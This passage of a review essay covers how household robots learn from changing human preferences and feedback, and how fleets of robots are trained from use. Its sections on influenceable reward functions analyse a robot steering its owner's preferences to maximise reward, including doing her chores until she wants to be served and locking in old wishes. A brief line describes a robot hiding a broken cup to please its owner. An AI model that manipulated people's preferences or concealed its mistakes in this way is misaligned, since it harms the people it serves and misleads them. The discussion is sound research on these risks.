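One remedy is to ask again before a preference is likely to have changed. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a robot weighs the expected value of an answer when deciding whether to ask, and it outperformed rival methods with fewer questions. The same reasoning applies to old preferences. Suppose there is a 2% chance each week that the owner has changed her mind about the basket, and a misplaced basket annoys her five times as much as a question does. Asking becomes worthwhile once the chance of a change passes one in five,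 which takes about 12 weeks. The interval should be much shorter for the robot's speed near the baby, where a mistake is far worse.

Some apparent changes in preference are differences between situations. If the woman wants 0.2 m/s while the baby is on the floor and 0.4 the rest of the time, a running estimate stays near 0.3 and is wrong in both cases. Keeping a separate estimate for each situation solves this, but each estimate is then based on only part of the evidence. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, reduce this problem by assuming that the situation changes how much a feature matters, while the underlying preference stays the same. For example, a person who values safety wants the robot to keep its distance from a hot stove but doesn't care about a cold one. The robot shows the person two scenes and asks in which it better respects one feature, such as distance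 from the stove. In simulation, this method reached the same accuracy as rival methods with a tenth as many questions about preferences, and 12 people were able to teach the robot their own context-dependent preferences.

What a person wants may also depend on their internal state. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) presents a method that models people as switching between modes, each with its own reward function, and learns how the switches depend on what others around them do. But knee pain is harder to see in a camera image than a hot stove, so the robot may still mistake a bad day's behavior for a new preference.

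Whichever method the robot uses, its owner must be able to understand what it is doing. In a study with 34 participants, *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) found that people valued digital assistants whose learning was stable and correctable. A robot that changes its speed after every remark would be hard to live with, even if its average error were small.

### When the robot causes the change

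People often discover what they want from a robot by using it. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, six blind participants used a guide robot in a museum over three weeks. In noisy or crowded places, they increasingly let it ask people to move, but they continued to speak for themselves in quiet ones. *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults* (2024) describes residents of care facilities who insisted they had no need to talk to a robot, but wanted it to stay and chat once they met it.

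People's preferences can change as they learn what they like, and what they learn can depend on what a robot does. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still discovering their own tastes. If the robot assumes that people like whatever they choose most often, it can mistake early experiments for settled preferences. A robot can also help people learn by influencing what they try, but that influence can also steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

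Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of possible states of the world, possible actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and one reward function. The robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

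In a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, the person's preferences, θ, can change. The robot's action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ, and each θ has its own reward function. The same day can therefore score well under yesterday's preferences and badly under today's. The model doesn't specify which score to use, so the designer has to choose, and the choice changes how the robot behaves.

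Take the woman in October, when her knee has healed. She wants to do the laundry and tidying herself to stay fit. Each day the robot either leaves the chores to her or does them. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that her habits change overnight: after a day of doing chores she wants to do them again, and after a day of being served she wants to be served. She would score a day like this:

| Her wish that day | Robot leaves the chores | Robot does the chores |
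|---|---|---|
| To do them herself | +1 | −3 |
| To have them done | −3 | +3 |

Suppose the designer scores each day by the woman's wishes that day. If the robot leaves the chores to her for ten days, it earns 10 points. If it does them all, it loses 3 points on the first day, when she objects, and gains 3 on each of the other nine, when she wants it to do them, for a total of 24. The best policy is therefore to override her on the first day and do the chores from then on. Carroll and colleagues call this objective *real-time reward*. They prove that, in a class of cases where influence happens once and can't be undone, a robot that plans far enough ahead will influence the person if her average reward afterward is higher than anything the robot could achieve without influence. In this example, the robot has to plan more than three days ahead.

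Suppose the designer scores every day by the wishes the woman had at the start. If the robot learned them in October, it leaves the chores to her, as she wants. But if it learned them in March, when she could barely walk, it does all the chores permanently. If she decides one morning to do her own laundry, the robot takes it away, which earns 3 points by her March wishes and makes her want to be served again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking her again every few months may not help, because after being served since March, she may well say that she likes it.

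Judging by a person's initial wishes can even lead a robot to make the person stop wanting those things. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life if he did. An assistant that scores everything by his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he is.

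In the home, the coffee-carrying arm that learns from pushes has little opportunity to change anyone's tastes, because it plans one movement at a time. The risk is greater with robots that a company rents out by the month and trains to maximise satisfaction or renewals over a year. The evidence that robots can influence people is mixed. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites healthcare research in which people followed instructions from a physical robot more readily than from a tablet, as well as studies that found no difference in trust between a robot and a virtual character or a smart speaker. Carroll and colleagues worked with small invented cases and assumed that the designer knows exactly how preferences change. Their results show which incentives follow from an objective, but not how strongly a real robot would act on them.

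### Which preference should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Applied to the woman who starts out wanting to do her own chores, they give these results over ten days:

| Objective | Wishes used to score each day | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she has that day | All the chores |
| Final | Those she has at the end | All the chores |
| Initial | Those she had at the start | Nothing |
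| Natural shifts | Those she would have had that day without the robot | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has that day, but the robot must not alter how her wishes develop | Nothing |
| Myopic | Those she has that day, with no planning beyond it | Nothing |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the declaration |
| ParetoUD | All she could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing | Nothing |

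Final reward relies on people's judgment in hindsight, which is often their best, but it also gives the robot the most freedom of any option because the woman's original objection never counts toward the score. Even with only one day to plan for, the robot would do the chores, because she would have come to approve by evening.

Most of the other objectives produce the right behaviour here only because doing nothing happens to be right. Suppose instead that she dislikes physiotherapy, and the robot can either leave her alone or coax her into doing her exercises. She resents the first session but enjoys the later ones. The scores are the same as before, yet most people would now want the robot to influence her. An objective based only on the scores can't distinguish this encouragement from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that retelling the story behind their own examples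 can reverse our judgement without changing the mathematics.

One response is to penalise influence by subtracting points from the robot's score for every day on which the woman's wishes differ from what they would have been without the robot. In the ten-day example, a penalty of 1.6 points a day makes it better for the robot to leave the chores to her. Over a longer period the penalty has to approach 2, and it would have to be higher still if she came to value being served at 6 points instead of 3. The designer has to set the penalty without being able to observe these values directly. The penalty also applies to the physiotherapy, so any amount large enough to keep the robot from spoiling her would also stop it from coaxing her into treatment.

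Both the penalty and the natural-shifts objective depend on knowing how her wishes would have developed without the robot, which nobody can observe once she has it. A maker could estimate this from similar households without a robot, or from her own habits before she bought it, but those habits become a poor guide after a few years in which she has had a baby and been injured. The comparison also treats the way her life would have gone without the robot as the standard, although she may have bought the robot to change that.

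The strictest protection is ParetoUD, which allows the robot to act only if no possible version of the person would be worse off, by that version's own preferences, than if the robot did nothing. It rules out both the unwanted service and the physiotherapy. If even one version would object to every kind of help, the robot must do nothing, which is a strange result for a robot bought to help.

Planning only one day ahead avoids these schemes with little loss in the chores example, but it can create other bad incentives. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces trust tomorrow, and a system that plans only for today cannot take that into account. A household robot that plans this way might hide a broken cup to keep its owner happier that evening.

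The remaining response is to leave the choice with the user. Andriella and colleagues call it *customisation* when users specify changes themselves, and consider it potentially more transparent than letting the robot infer them. It also takes effort and disadvantages people who lack the time, confidence or technical skill to adjust the settings. More importantly, the robot still influences the choice. If it does the woman's chores each day and asks her each evening whether it should do tomorrow's, she will say yes. Even a neutral robot has to phrase its question somehow, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in which wording changed what people said they preferred. It would help to show her how her habits have changed since January and ask whether she is happy about it, because she would then be judging the change itself.

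Kanwal and Tran think it is a mistake to look for an uninfluenced preference, since every tool shapes what people want. They propose that designers aim for the person's wellbeing but rule out policies that influence her in unacceptable ways. One of their conditions limits how much conflict a system may cause between someone's layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values. That would count against the robot that does all the chores, since the woman's wish to be served conflicts with her commitment to staying fit. Another condition, *reflective endorsement*, requires that she not regret the whole course of events, looking back at the end. On its own, this condition has the same weakness as final reward, because a woman who has grown used to being served may have no regrets. It is only useful alongside the proposal's limits on manipulation, and somebody has to choose those limits.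 Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch for others to refine.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a changing population rather than one changing user. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preference change in every round and studies how well an assistant can do when it sees only the person's actions. But it assumes that earlier rounds don't affect these changes, which rules out any influence by the assistant on the person's preferences. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that hands over tools in a workshop, but much less reasonable for one that a family lives with for ten years.

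Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single correct objective exists, but they take some comfort in how people help friends and relatives whose preferences change without having a theory of how to do it. For everyday matters, a robot could do roughly the same by following its owner's present wish, checking now and then whether it still holds, and never judging its own actions by what the owner will come to want. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a wrongly learned preference can be a safety problem for a humanoid, since it may determine how much force the robot uses. It therefore makes sense for the robot to act at once on a request for less speed or force, but to confirm a request for more.

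### When the latest request may not serve the person

Following a person's present wish is harder to defend when the person has reason to distrust it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The stakes are higher with addiction. A man who has stopped drinking might ask his robot in January never to bring him alcohol, then ask for a beer one evening in March. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often plan to hold out for a better outcome, then reverse their choice as the temptation gets close. This is a reason to give the January request extra weight, especially since he made it with such evenings in mind.

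But holding him to it forever would be lock-in. In January, he could set a waiting period so that withdrawing the instruction takes effect only after, say, two days. A craving would usually pass in that time, but a considered change of mind would last. If the robot only declines to fetch the beer during the wait, he can still get it himself. Blocking the refrigerator would be controlling him, which he never asked for.

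When a person has dementia, a robot can't assume that she will eventually be able to resolve her conflicting preferences herself. Suppose a woman in the early stages of the disease tells her robot never to let her go out alone at night, and two years later she demands at 3 a.m. that it open the front door. Comparing her wishes with how they would have developed without the robot doesn't help, because the disease would have changed them anyway. Kanwal and Tran point to bioethicists, who ask whether a person has the capacity to make a decision and distinguish autonomous preferences from those produced by coercion or illness. The robot can detect that her requests have changed, but it can't judge her capacity from that change, so it should call another person about the door.

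But her earlier preferences shouldn't always take priority. If she used to hate pop music and now enjoys it, nobody benefits when the robot plays the string quartets she once asked for. The care residents who refused to talk to a robot and then wanted its company had good reason to change their minds, and a person with dementia may have a good reason too, even if she can't explain it. For music, tea and company, what she enjoys now is probably the better guide, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse.

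A child has no earlier, settled wishes for the robot to return to. A six-year-old who asks the robot to tidy her room every day is in the same position as the woman with the chores, except that the child may never have formed the habit of tidying. The robot can't aim to avoid all influence, since bringing up a child consists largely of influencing her. Andriella and colleagues cite a study in which learners gained more from a personalised robot tutor in the room than from the same kind of tutoring by a voice or an on-screen character, and parents might buy a robot for that reason. The robot also can't defer to the adult she will become, because its own behaviour helps to determine what that adult thinks. Her parents have to decide nearly everything at first. If they set a rule when she is six, such as having the robot tell them whenever she leaves the garden, they should review it as she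 grows, and by the time she is fifteen she should have a say in whether the robot keeps it.

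## How can feedback given later or from a distance change a robot?

People often notice a problem after the robot has finished, or when they were never in the room. The feedback they give later, often away from the robot, is called *asynchronous feedback*. Suppose the woman also has a dog, and the robot tidies while the family sleeps. In October she finds the dog's water bowl upside down in the hall on three mornings out of fourteen. She was asleep each time and couldn't push the robot away or tell it to stop, so she types into the maker's app, "It hits the dog's bowl at night."

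A robot may be able to learn from feedback that is only a few minutes late without the maker's help. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the robot's control program. The system asks a person for a correction when it detects a failure or finishes an attempt, and turns the answer into a short rule or piece of code. It consults these rules whenever it writes a new program, so the person doesn't have to repeat the correction the next day. The bowl is a harder case because the robot didn't register a failure and the woman doesn't know what it was doing at the time, so somebody has to investigate.

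### What reaches the maker

A maker can collect late feedback in several ways, and each leaves something out.

| Channel | What the maker receives | What the maker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Button that saves the last few minutes | Sensor data and the robot's commands | The user's reason for pressing it, and anything older than the recording |
| Rating in an app | A score for a whole task or day | Which part was bad, and why |
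| Voice note | The complaint in the user's words, often with a reason | The exact time, and what the robot sensed |
| Support ticket | A description, perhaps with a log attached | Problems that users don't bother to write about |
| Remote review of video | An outsider's judgement of what the robot visibly did | Forces, and what the owner wanted |
| Phone tool for showing a better movement | An example of what to do instead | How hard the robot should press or grip |

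A robot with a save button would keep recording over its oldest footage, like a car's dashboard camera, until somebody pressed the button. This suits a person who sees the collision, but the woman doesn't find the bowl until breakfast, hours after the footage has been overwritten. She could easily send the maker a one-star rating for the night, but its engineers would learn almost nothing from it because the robot made thousands of movements that night. Her sentence is more useful because it gives an object and a time of day, which an engineer could use with the robot's own records to start work.

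Boston Dynamics describes such records unusually clearly in the *Stretch Privacy Notice*, which covers its warehouse robot, Stretch. The robot sends two kinds of data whenever it has a connection. Performance metrics are counts, such as hours of operation, cases picked and faults, and contain no images. Service logs contain raw sensor data, details of how the robot interpreted them, and sometimes camera images. The metrics would probably leave out a collision with the dog's bowl, because a robot doesn't count a collision as a fault if it doesn't detect it.

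Video review has its own limits. For *R2S-Eval* (2026), three people watched the same 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings and chose the better performance in each pair. They all agreed on 78.5% of the pairs in one setting and 80% in the other. Guessing would produce unanimous choices 25% of the time, so the reviewers were clearly responding to real differences, but they split two to one on about a fifth of the pairs. They were also judging smoothness, force and task completion in general. A stranger can't tell from a video what a particular owner wants, such as for the robot to stay out of the hall.

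### The path of one report

The maker's staff first have to find the log. The woman gave no date, so they search the motion-sensor data from her robot's recent nights for a jolt near where the bowl stands. They will find something useful only if the robot stored the right data. *Compounding Physical RSI* (2026), which describes a way to turn failed runs into better policies, keeps a standard record of each run, including the task, the instruction, the outcome and the points where one stage of the task ended and the next began. It also timestamps the robot's observations, states and actions on a single clock. With such a record, an engineer can search for every night-time run that passed through the hall instead of watching hours of video.

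Then the engineers try to make the fault happen again, which is easier in simulation. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team's entry to a competition in simulated housework. The team saved the simulator's state so that they could return to a chosen moment and experiment from there. In a real hall, the engineers have to recreate the conditions, with a similar bowl, a similar floor and the lights off. If the robot passes the bowl safely in ten runs with the lights on but hits it in four out of ten in the dark, they have a likely cause and a way to check a remedy.

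Before choosing one, they have to decide whether the robot made an error or followed a preference that the woman doesn't share. Nobody wants an overturned bowl, so this looks like an error. But another owner could use the same sentence about a robot that moves the bowl on purpose to clean under it and wakes the dog with the scraping. Some households would prefer the clean floor and others the quiet, so the right fix in that case is a rule stored for that home alone. If the log leaves any doubt, they could settle it by messaging the woman to ask whether the bowl was upside down or just out of place.

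To use an error to improve the robot, engineers need to add a label, a test or both. *Compounding Physical RSI* points out that a failed run does not show what the robot should have done instead. An engineer might mark the bowl in the dark images so the vision software learns to recognise it, or steer the robot round the bowl by remote control and save that as a demonstration. A test could require the robot to pass the bowl in a dark room without touching it, with the bowl in each of twenty positions. After the repair, the test can still catch the fault if a later update brings it back.

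The software change can be small or large. A no-go circle around the bowl would protect it tonight, in this house, until somebody moves the bowl. Retraining the vision software takes longer but could help every household with a dark floor. Failed runs can supply some of the material for retraining. Robo-COP, the system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), collects skills that a robot performed correctly during failed attempts. It verifies each retrained policy before the robot adopts it.

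Finally, the maker should tell the woman what it found, which version contains the fix and what she can do until it arrives. Whatever the law requires, the maker has a practical reason to reply, because only she can check the repair in her hall.

### Which action, and which version?

Even with a good log, engineers may blame the wrong action or try to fix a behavior that the current software no longer has.

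When feedback comes quickly, a simple rule can match it to an action. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022), people rated a system while it carried out their written instructions. The researchers assumed that people took 0.2 seconds to react, so they assigned each rating to the action under way 0.2 seconds earlier. An action with no rating took its value from the next rated action if there was one within eight steps.

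Even short delays in feedback can impair a robot's learning. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) reports that human feedback could make existing learning methods worse if they treated late feedback as immediate. Its own method assumed a spread of possible delays and worked even when the real delays followed a different pattern. But *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a review, warns that a poor guess about the delays can greatly affect performance.

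Neither approach could handle a complaint made at breakfast about something the robot did overnight. A robot that picks ten movements a second makes two in 0.2 seconds and 288,000 in an eight-hour night. Engineers can't identify the right movement by assuming a delay, so they have to look for the event itself. The mistake may also have come before the impact. The robot may have hit the bowl because it chose a bad route twenty seconds earlier, or because it had mapped the hall in daylight, when the bowl stood elsewhere.

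In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write programs for a simulated robot arm, then repair them after reading reports of varying detail on what went wrong. The first programs succeeded in 3% of unseen trials. The repaired programs succeeded in 25% when the reports gave only the result of each whole attempt, 36% when they covered each separate motion, and 52% when they covered each meaningful step, including steps such as locating an object.

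In one task, a robot had to hang up a wrench. An agent told only that the attempt had failed kept rewriting the final reach, and its programs succeeded 7% of the time. The mistake was in an earlier step, the estimate of where the wrench's ring was. Step-by-step reports revealed this, and success rose to 90%. But more detail did not always help. In packing syringes, the success rate was 90% with reports on whole attempts and only 50% with step-by-step reports.

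How much a robot improves depends on the agent that repairs its program as well as on the user's report. In a separate comparison with more built-in skills available, Claude Opus 5 at an extra-high effort setting improved from 45% to 74% after two rounds of feedback. Claude Sonnet 5 also started at 45% but reached 46% with the same kind of feedback. The human-written programs scored 82%. A maker that gives users' reports to a coding agent should therefore test how well the agent diagnoses faults as well as how well it writes programs.

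The second problem is that a complaint can be outdated. If the maker updated the woman's robot on Tuesday, a report about Monday night concerns a policy the robot no longer uses. Robo-COP's own notes can become outdated in the same way, so it revises its memory whenever the policy changes.

A week without collisions in the hall wouldn't prove that the update fixed the fault. The old version hit the bowl on three nights out of fourteen. If the new version is just as bad and each night is independent of the others, it still has an 18% chance of going seven nights without a collision. The chance of having no collisions falls below 5% only after thirteen nights. In a test room, engineers can run the robot past a bowl thirteen times in one morning.

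### Letting strangers guide a robot's practice

Late feedback is much easier to use when nobody has to match it to an action. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) presents GEAR, a system in which remote users see two situations the robot has been in and say which is closer to the goal. For example, one spot in a room is nearer the door than another no matter which policy brought the robot there, so the user's answer is still valid hours later.

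GEAR uses people's answers to estimate how far each situation is from the goal, such as the far corner of a living room. It does this with the same choice formula as the robots that learn from preferences. From the places the robot has already visited, it discards those the robot probably can't reach from where it stands. It estimates this from how often similar pairs of starting point and destination appear in the robot's past experience. It then picks one of the remaining places as a temporary target, or sub-goal. The robot goes there and moves at random for a while, which may lead it somewhere new. If no place looks reachable, the robot explores at random right away.

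The robot chooses its sub-goal at random, with the probability of each place proportional to exp(−d), where d is the place's estimated distance from the goal. For three places with distances of 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%. If wrong answers have caused the best place to be ranked second here, the robot still tries it about a quarter of the time.

The robot learns its movements from its own attempts. The system records each trip as an example of how to reach the place where the robot ended up, even if it was aiming for another. If a person wrongly says that the sofa is closer to the far corner, the robot goes to the sofa and loses some time, but the trip still correctly shows how to reach the sofa. In a method that turns people's answers into a reward and maximises it, the same mistake would become part of what the robot tries to achieve. Once the robot reaches the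 corner, its starting point becomes the new goal, so it practises in both directions and nobody has to carry it back.

Balsells and colleagues tested GEAR on two real robots, starting each with about ten demonstrations by remote control. A small wheeled robot learned to cross a living room full of obstacles, using 453 comparisons from 40 people over eight hours. A robot arm learned to push a bowl between two corners of an arena, using 200 comparisons from 22 people in one hour. The researchers report that both robots improved steadily. Somebody still had to free the bowl from a corner about once every half hour. The tests also relied on cameras to track the robots and the bowl, and such tracking takes considerable tuning to set up.

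Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, gave the answers. They earned $0.50 for twelve questions, which took about two minutes. In a related simulated test, four of the twelve questions had known answers, and the team excluded 12 of the 78 workers for failing its checks. The robot learned from the remaining non-experts about as well as from experts. This screening makes it harder to say how many wrong answers GEAR could tolerate. More importantly for an owner, the researchers chose the goal. Strangers can help a robot learn to cross the hall, but they can't know that the owner would rather it waited until morning. Balsells and colleagues also warn that learning by exploration can be dangerous, which is a serious objection in a house with a baby.

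*RoboArena* (2025) uses remote comparisons to rank finished policies rather than to guide practice. Evaluators in different places compared seven general-purpose policies in more than 600 paired episodes on real robots, and the resulting ranking was more accurate than one from conventional tests at a central site. *RoboReward* (2026) tries to replace human evaluators with vision-language models that score a robot's attempts. No model it tested was good at every kind of task. Scores from its own model trained a real robot better than scores from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but human scores worked best.

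### Showing a better movement with a phone

A comparison gives one bit of information, while a demonstration can show a whole movement. To correct a policy with demonstrations, people usually run it on a robot and take over when it makes a mistake, which takes patience and a willingness to let the robot fail. *RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets people correct a policy this way without a robot.

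The user holds a gripper with a phone and a wide-angle lens mounted on it. The gripper has the same shape as the robot's and costs about $70 in parts, not counting the phone. The phone sends its camera images to a server, which runs the current policy and returns the path the robot would take, all in less than 150 milliseconds. The screen shows the path as a row of virtual coins overlaid on the real room, tilted to show the angle of the gripper. The user follows the coins while the path looks sensible. When it doesn't, she records the right movement by hand.

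The phone also warns her if it loses track of its position or if the robot's arm couldn't make the movement. In two sessions of 50 recordings each, in a room with few visual landmarks, this feedback cut the share of unusable recordings from 30% to zero. Each correction goes immediately to a training server, which mixes new corrections and original demonstrations in equal parts so that the policy keeps its earlier skills. Within minutes, the coins on the screen come from an updated policy.

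Fang and colleagues tested the phone method on sorting blocks, pouring seasoning, folding a towel and putting snacks in a bag. It was up to twice as data-efficient as collecting more demonstrations. For block sorting, they also compared it with correcting a real robot as it worked. After 50 corrections, the phone method scored 0.91 out of 1 and the robot method 0.88, but 20 trials of each were too few to show which was better. The phone method had a clearer advantage in time, taking 56 seconds per correction instead of 92.

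Corrections recorded after remote video review can make a robot worse. On the towel task, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.50 after an expert watched videos of the robot's failures and recorded corrections. With RoboPocket, it reached 0.88. Fang and colleagues suggest that seeing what the current policy would do helps people avoid recording misleading examples.

The team then sent four users to four rooms to improve one shared policy for sorting blocks. Twelve corrections per room raised the score from 0.42 to 0.82 in one difficult room and from 0.52 to 0.81 in another. Collecting all 48 corrections in one room gave slightly better results in that room (0.86 against 0.81), but spreading them over all four gave better results in the other three (0.93 against 0.87). A maker that wants a policy to work in many homes therefore has a reason to ask many households for a few corrections each.

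It is less certain that ordinary owners could do this. Ten volunteers with varying experience tried the system after a ten-minute warm-up, and all found that the coins helped them spot the policy's mistakes. The movements recorded by non-experts covered much the same situations as the experimenters' movements, but the team did not train separate policies on each group's movements to see whether they were equally good. The coins show where the gripper will go but not how hard it will squeeze, so a user can't spot a grip that will crush a paper cup. RoboPocket would be useful if the arm knocked over the dog's bowl while picking up a toy, but a handheld gripper is the wrong tool for correcting the robot's driving if the wheels hit the bowl.

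### Who sees inside the home?

RoboPocket sends images of the room to a server, and most other useful reports also contain some record of somebody's home. For the report about the bowl, the engineers need perhaps only ten seconds of data from either side of the collision: the images from the camera facing the floor, the robot's position, its planned path, its commands and the jolt, together with the software version. They don't need sound, images of the bedrooms or data from the rest of the night. Some images are hard to avoid, because a floor plan can show that the robot took a bad route but not why it failed to detect the bowl. Boston Dynamics lists collisions among the faults for which it uses camera images.

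The robot can do much of the selection itself. It can keep a rolling recording at home, cut out the seconds around the jolt, blur any people and show the clip to the owner before sending it. The blurring should happen on the robot, since a maker that blurs images on its own servers has already received the faces. However, if the robot swerved into the bowl to avoid somebody's foot, blurring the foot could hide the cause, so the owner may sometimes have to choose between privacy and a repair.

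Boston Dynamics gives its customer support staff and certain people who work on improving the product access to service logs. It deletes the logs after six months unless it still needs them for a service request or to improve performance, and the second exception could cover a great deal. Customers can see their performance metrics but can't inspect the logs, which remain encrypted until a technician examines them. A warehouse company might accept that, but a household would be sending out pictures of the family without being able to check them.

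Remote operation exposes more than a log does. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that a 1X employee controlling the company's humanoid NEO can see and hear what goes on around it. According to The Jerusalem Post, owners can use an app to decide when an operator may take over, to blur people and to mark parts of the home as off limits. The company's chief executive conceded that a security breach is always possible, and argued that 1X can't improve the product without customers' data. When NEO went on sale, OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025) recorded the privacy risk but no actual harm.

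Some services offer less choice. The startup Tau Robotics sends a remotely operated humanoid to clean homes in the San Francisco area. It charges $30 an hour, according to Song (2026) in *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. The robot's cameras record the rooms and what the residents do, and customers can't turn them off during the cleaning, according to Antipov (2026) in *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей*. People seem uneasy about such arrangements. TechRadar asked its followers about a robot that learns from data in their homes, and 340 of 870 called it awful and a total breach of privacy, according to *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. Another 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, and only 48 were happy with it. The respondents chose to answer, so the poll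 is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

A person who agrees to share data may later change her mind, and deleting her recordings does not remove what the robot learned from them. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, studied this in simulation, with three scripted users who took turns correcting a robot. They wanted to recover the robot that would have existed if one user had never taken part. Deleting that user's corrections and retraining on all the others at once did not produce that robot, mainly because it lost the order of training. When users corrected the robot by taking over completely, returning to the version saved before that user's first session and repeating the other users' sessions from that point in order was enough.

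When users only nudged the robot, none of the methods worked. A nudge mixes the person's wish with what the robot was already doing, so the other users' corrections contained traces of the habits that the departed user had taught it. Continuing to use the robot without her removed most of her influence. One habit that everyone else opposed fell to 15% of its original strength and stayed there as long as her old corrections remained in the training data. It fell to 2% once the researchers deleted them. The more exact remedy has the drawback that the maker must have kept a dated record of every correction by the rest of the household to make the robot forget one member.

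## What do fleets of robots learn from being used?

Suppose a household robot handles ten glasses a day and drops one in every 2,000. Its owner sees this about twice a year, too rarely for her corrections to teach the robot much. A thousand such robots together drop five glasses a day. Fleet learning pools their recordings. Most of these show routine work, and some show mistakes that no robot should copy, so the maker needs a way to decide what the policy should learn from each one.

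### From interventions to practice

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presented Sirius, an early system in which an operator watched a robot arm and took over by remote control when it was about to fail. The robot learned by copying recorded actions. Training gave the operator's interventions enough weight to make up half of the examples, however rare they were. If they were 5% of the recordings, each one counted ten times as much as it otherwise would. Training ignored the robot's last 15 actions before each intervention, because the operator took about two seconds to react and the robot was probably already going wrong in that time.

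After three rounds of work and retraining, Sirius's success rate on two real tasks, inserting gears and packing coffee pods, was 27% higher than that of the best earlier methods. Each method had 32 trials on each task. Liu and colleagues also found that recordings with few interventions were of little use. On one simulated task, they discarded the runs with the fewest interventions first until 15% of the data remained, and the policy did at least as well as with all of it.

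Sirius needed an operator to watch constantly. *ARMADA* (2025) added automatic failure detection so that one person could supervise several robots. Its intervention rate was higher than Sirius's at first, but fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of fine-tuning, compared with 8.8 for Sirius.

Interventions fix large mistakes better than small ones. An operator can stop a robot from dropping a cup, but can't easily show it how to do everything slightly faster. The robot has to learn that from its own attempts. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method for learning this way developed at Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5.

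In RECAP, a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The system then trains a *value function*, a network that takes the camera images and the instruction and predicts how many more steps the robot needs to succeed. This forecast makes it possible to judge each action separately, by what researchers call its *advantage*:

advantage = steps expected before − steps taken − steps expected afterwards

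Suppose the forecast for folding a shirt is 100 more steps. If the forecast is 60 after 20 steps, the robot is 20 steps ahead, so the advantage is 100 − 20 − 60 = 20. If a sleeve slips and the new forecast is 110 instead, the advantage is 100 − 20 − 110 = −30. The system labels each recorded action good or bad according to its advantage, but always labels human corrections good. It then trains the policy on all the actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot goes back to work, the system always supplies the "good" label, so the policy reproduces the better part of its past behaviour.

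RECAP more than doubled the number of espressos and mixed laundry items that the robots completed per hour, and roughly halved their failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of practice without human corrections raised hourly output by 50%. When the robots assembled cardboard boxes, however, their output fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

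Recordings from commercial robots can help too. Weave ships robots that run Physical Intelligence's models. Physical Intelligence reports that adding data from Weave to the early stage of training reduced missed grasps by 42% and interventions by 50%.

### One policy, sixteen robots

RECAP works in batches. The robots collect data, engineers retrain the policy, and the cycle starts again. *SOP* (2026) made the process continuous. Its robots stream their recordings to a central computer and receive updated policies while they work. Performance rose almost in proportion to the number of robots. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built on this system to train a single policy for eight tasks.

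The robots' training started offline, with recordings of expert demonstrations, runs by earlier policies (including failures), and sessions in which people deliberately explored how things go wrong. Then 16 two-armed robots started work on five tasks. Four restocked groceries, and three were assigned to each of the others: brewing tea, mixing cocktails, juicing fruit and packing shoes. An operator took over when a robot needed correcting. All the runs went into a shared store, and a central computer trained the policy on a mixture of these and the older recordings. After every 50 training steps, it sent the latest policy to all the robots. This stage lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data.

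The robots earned a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. Since brewing tea takes several minutes, the system has to estimate how promising each moment along the way is. Wang and colleagues' value model predicts a range of values for each moment rather than a single number. For example, in ten recordings of a robot holding the lid of a juicer, six of the actions that followed might be worth 0.9, because they usually led to juice, and four might be worth 0.2. The average would be 0.62, which matches none of the actions. The system instead uses a point within the range, such as the median (0.9 here), as the value of reaching that moment. When the range is wide, it picks a lower point to avoid overconfidence.

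Wang and colleagues argue that predicting a range preserves rare successes that a single number would hide. This explanation is doubtful, because the point in the range that their system picked in offline training was on average barely above the median, and one good action in ten wouldn't move it. But predicting a range clearly helped, since the score on the four long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when the system predicted a single number instead.

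The last step is to update the policy so that valuable actions become more likely. The method aims for

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(Q / λ)

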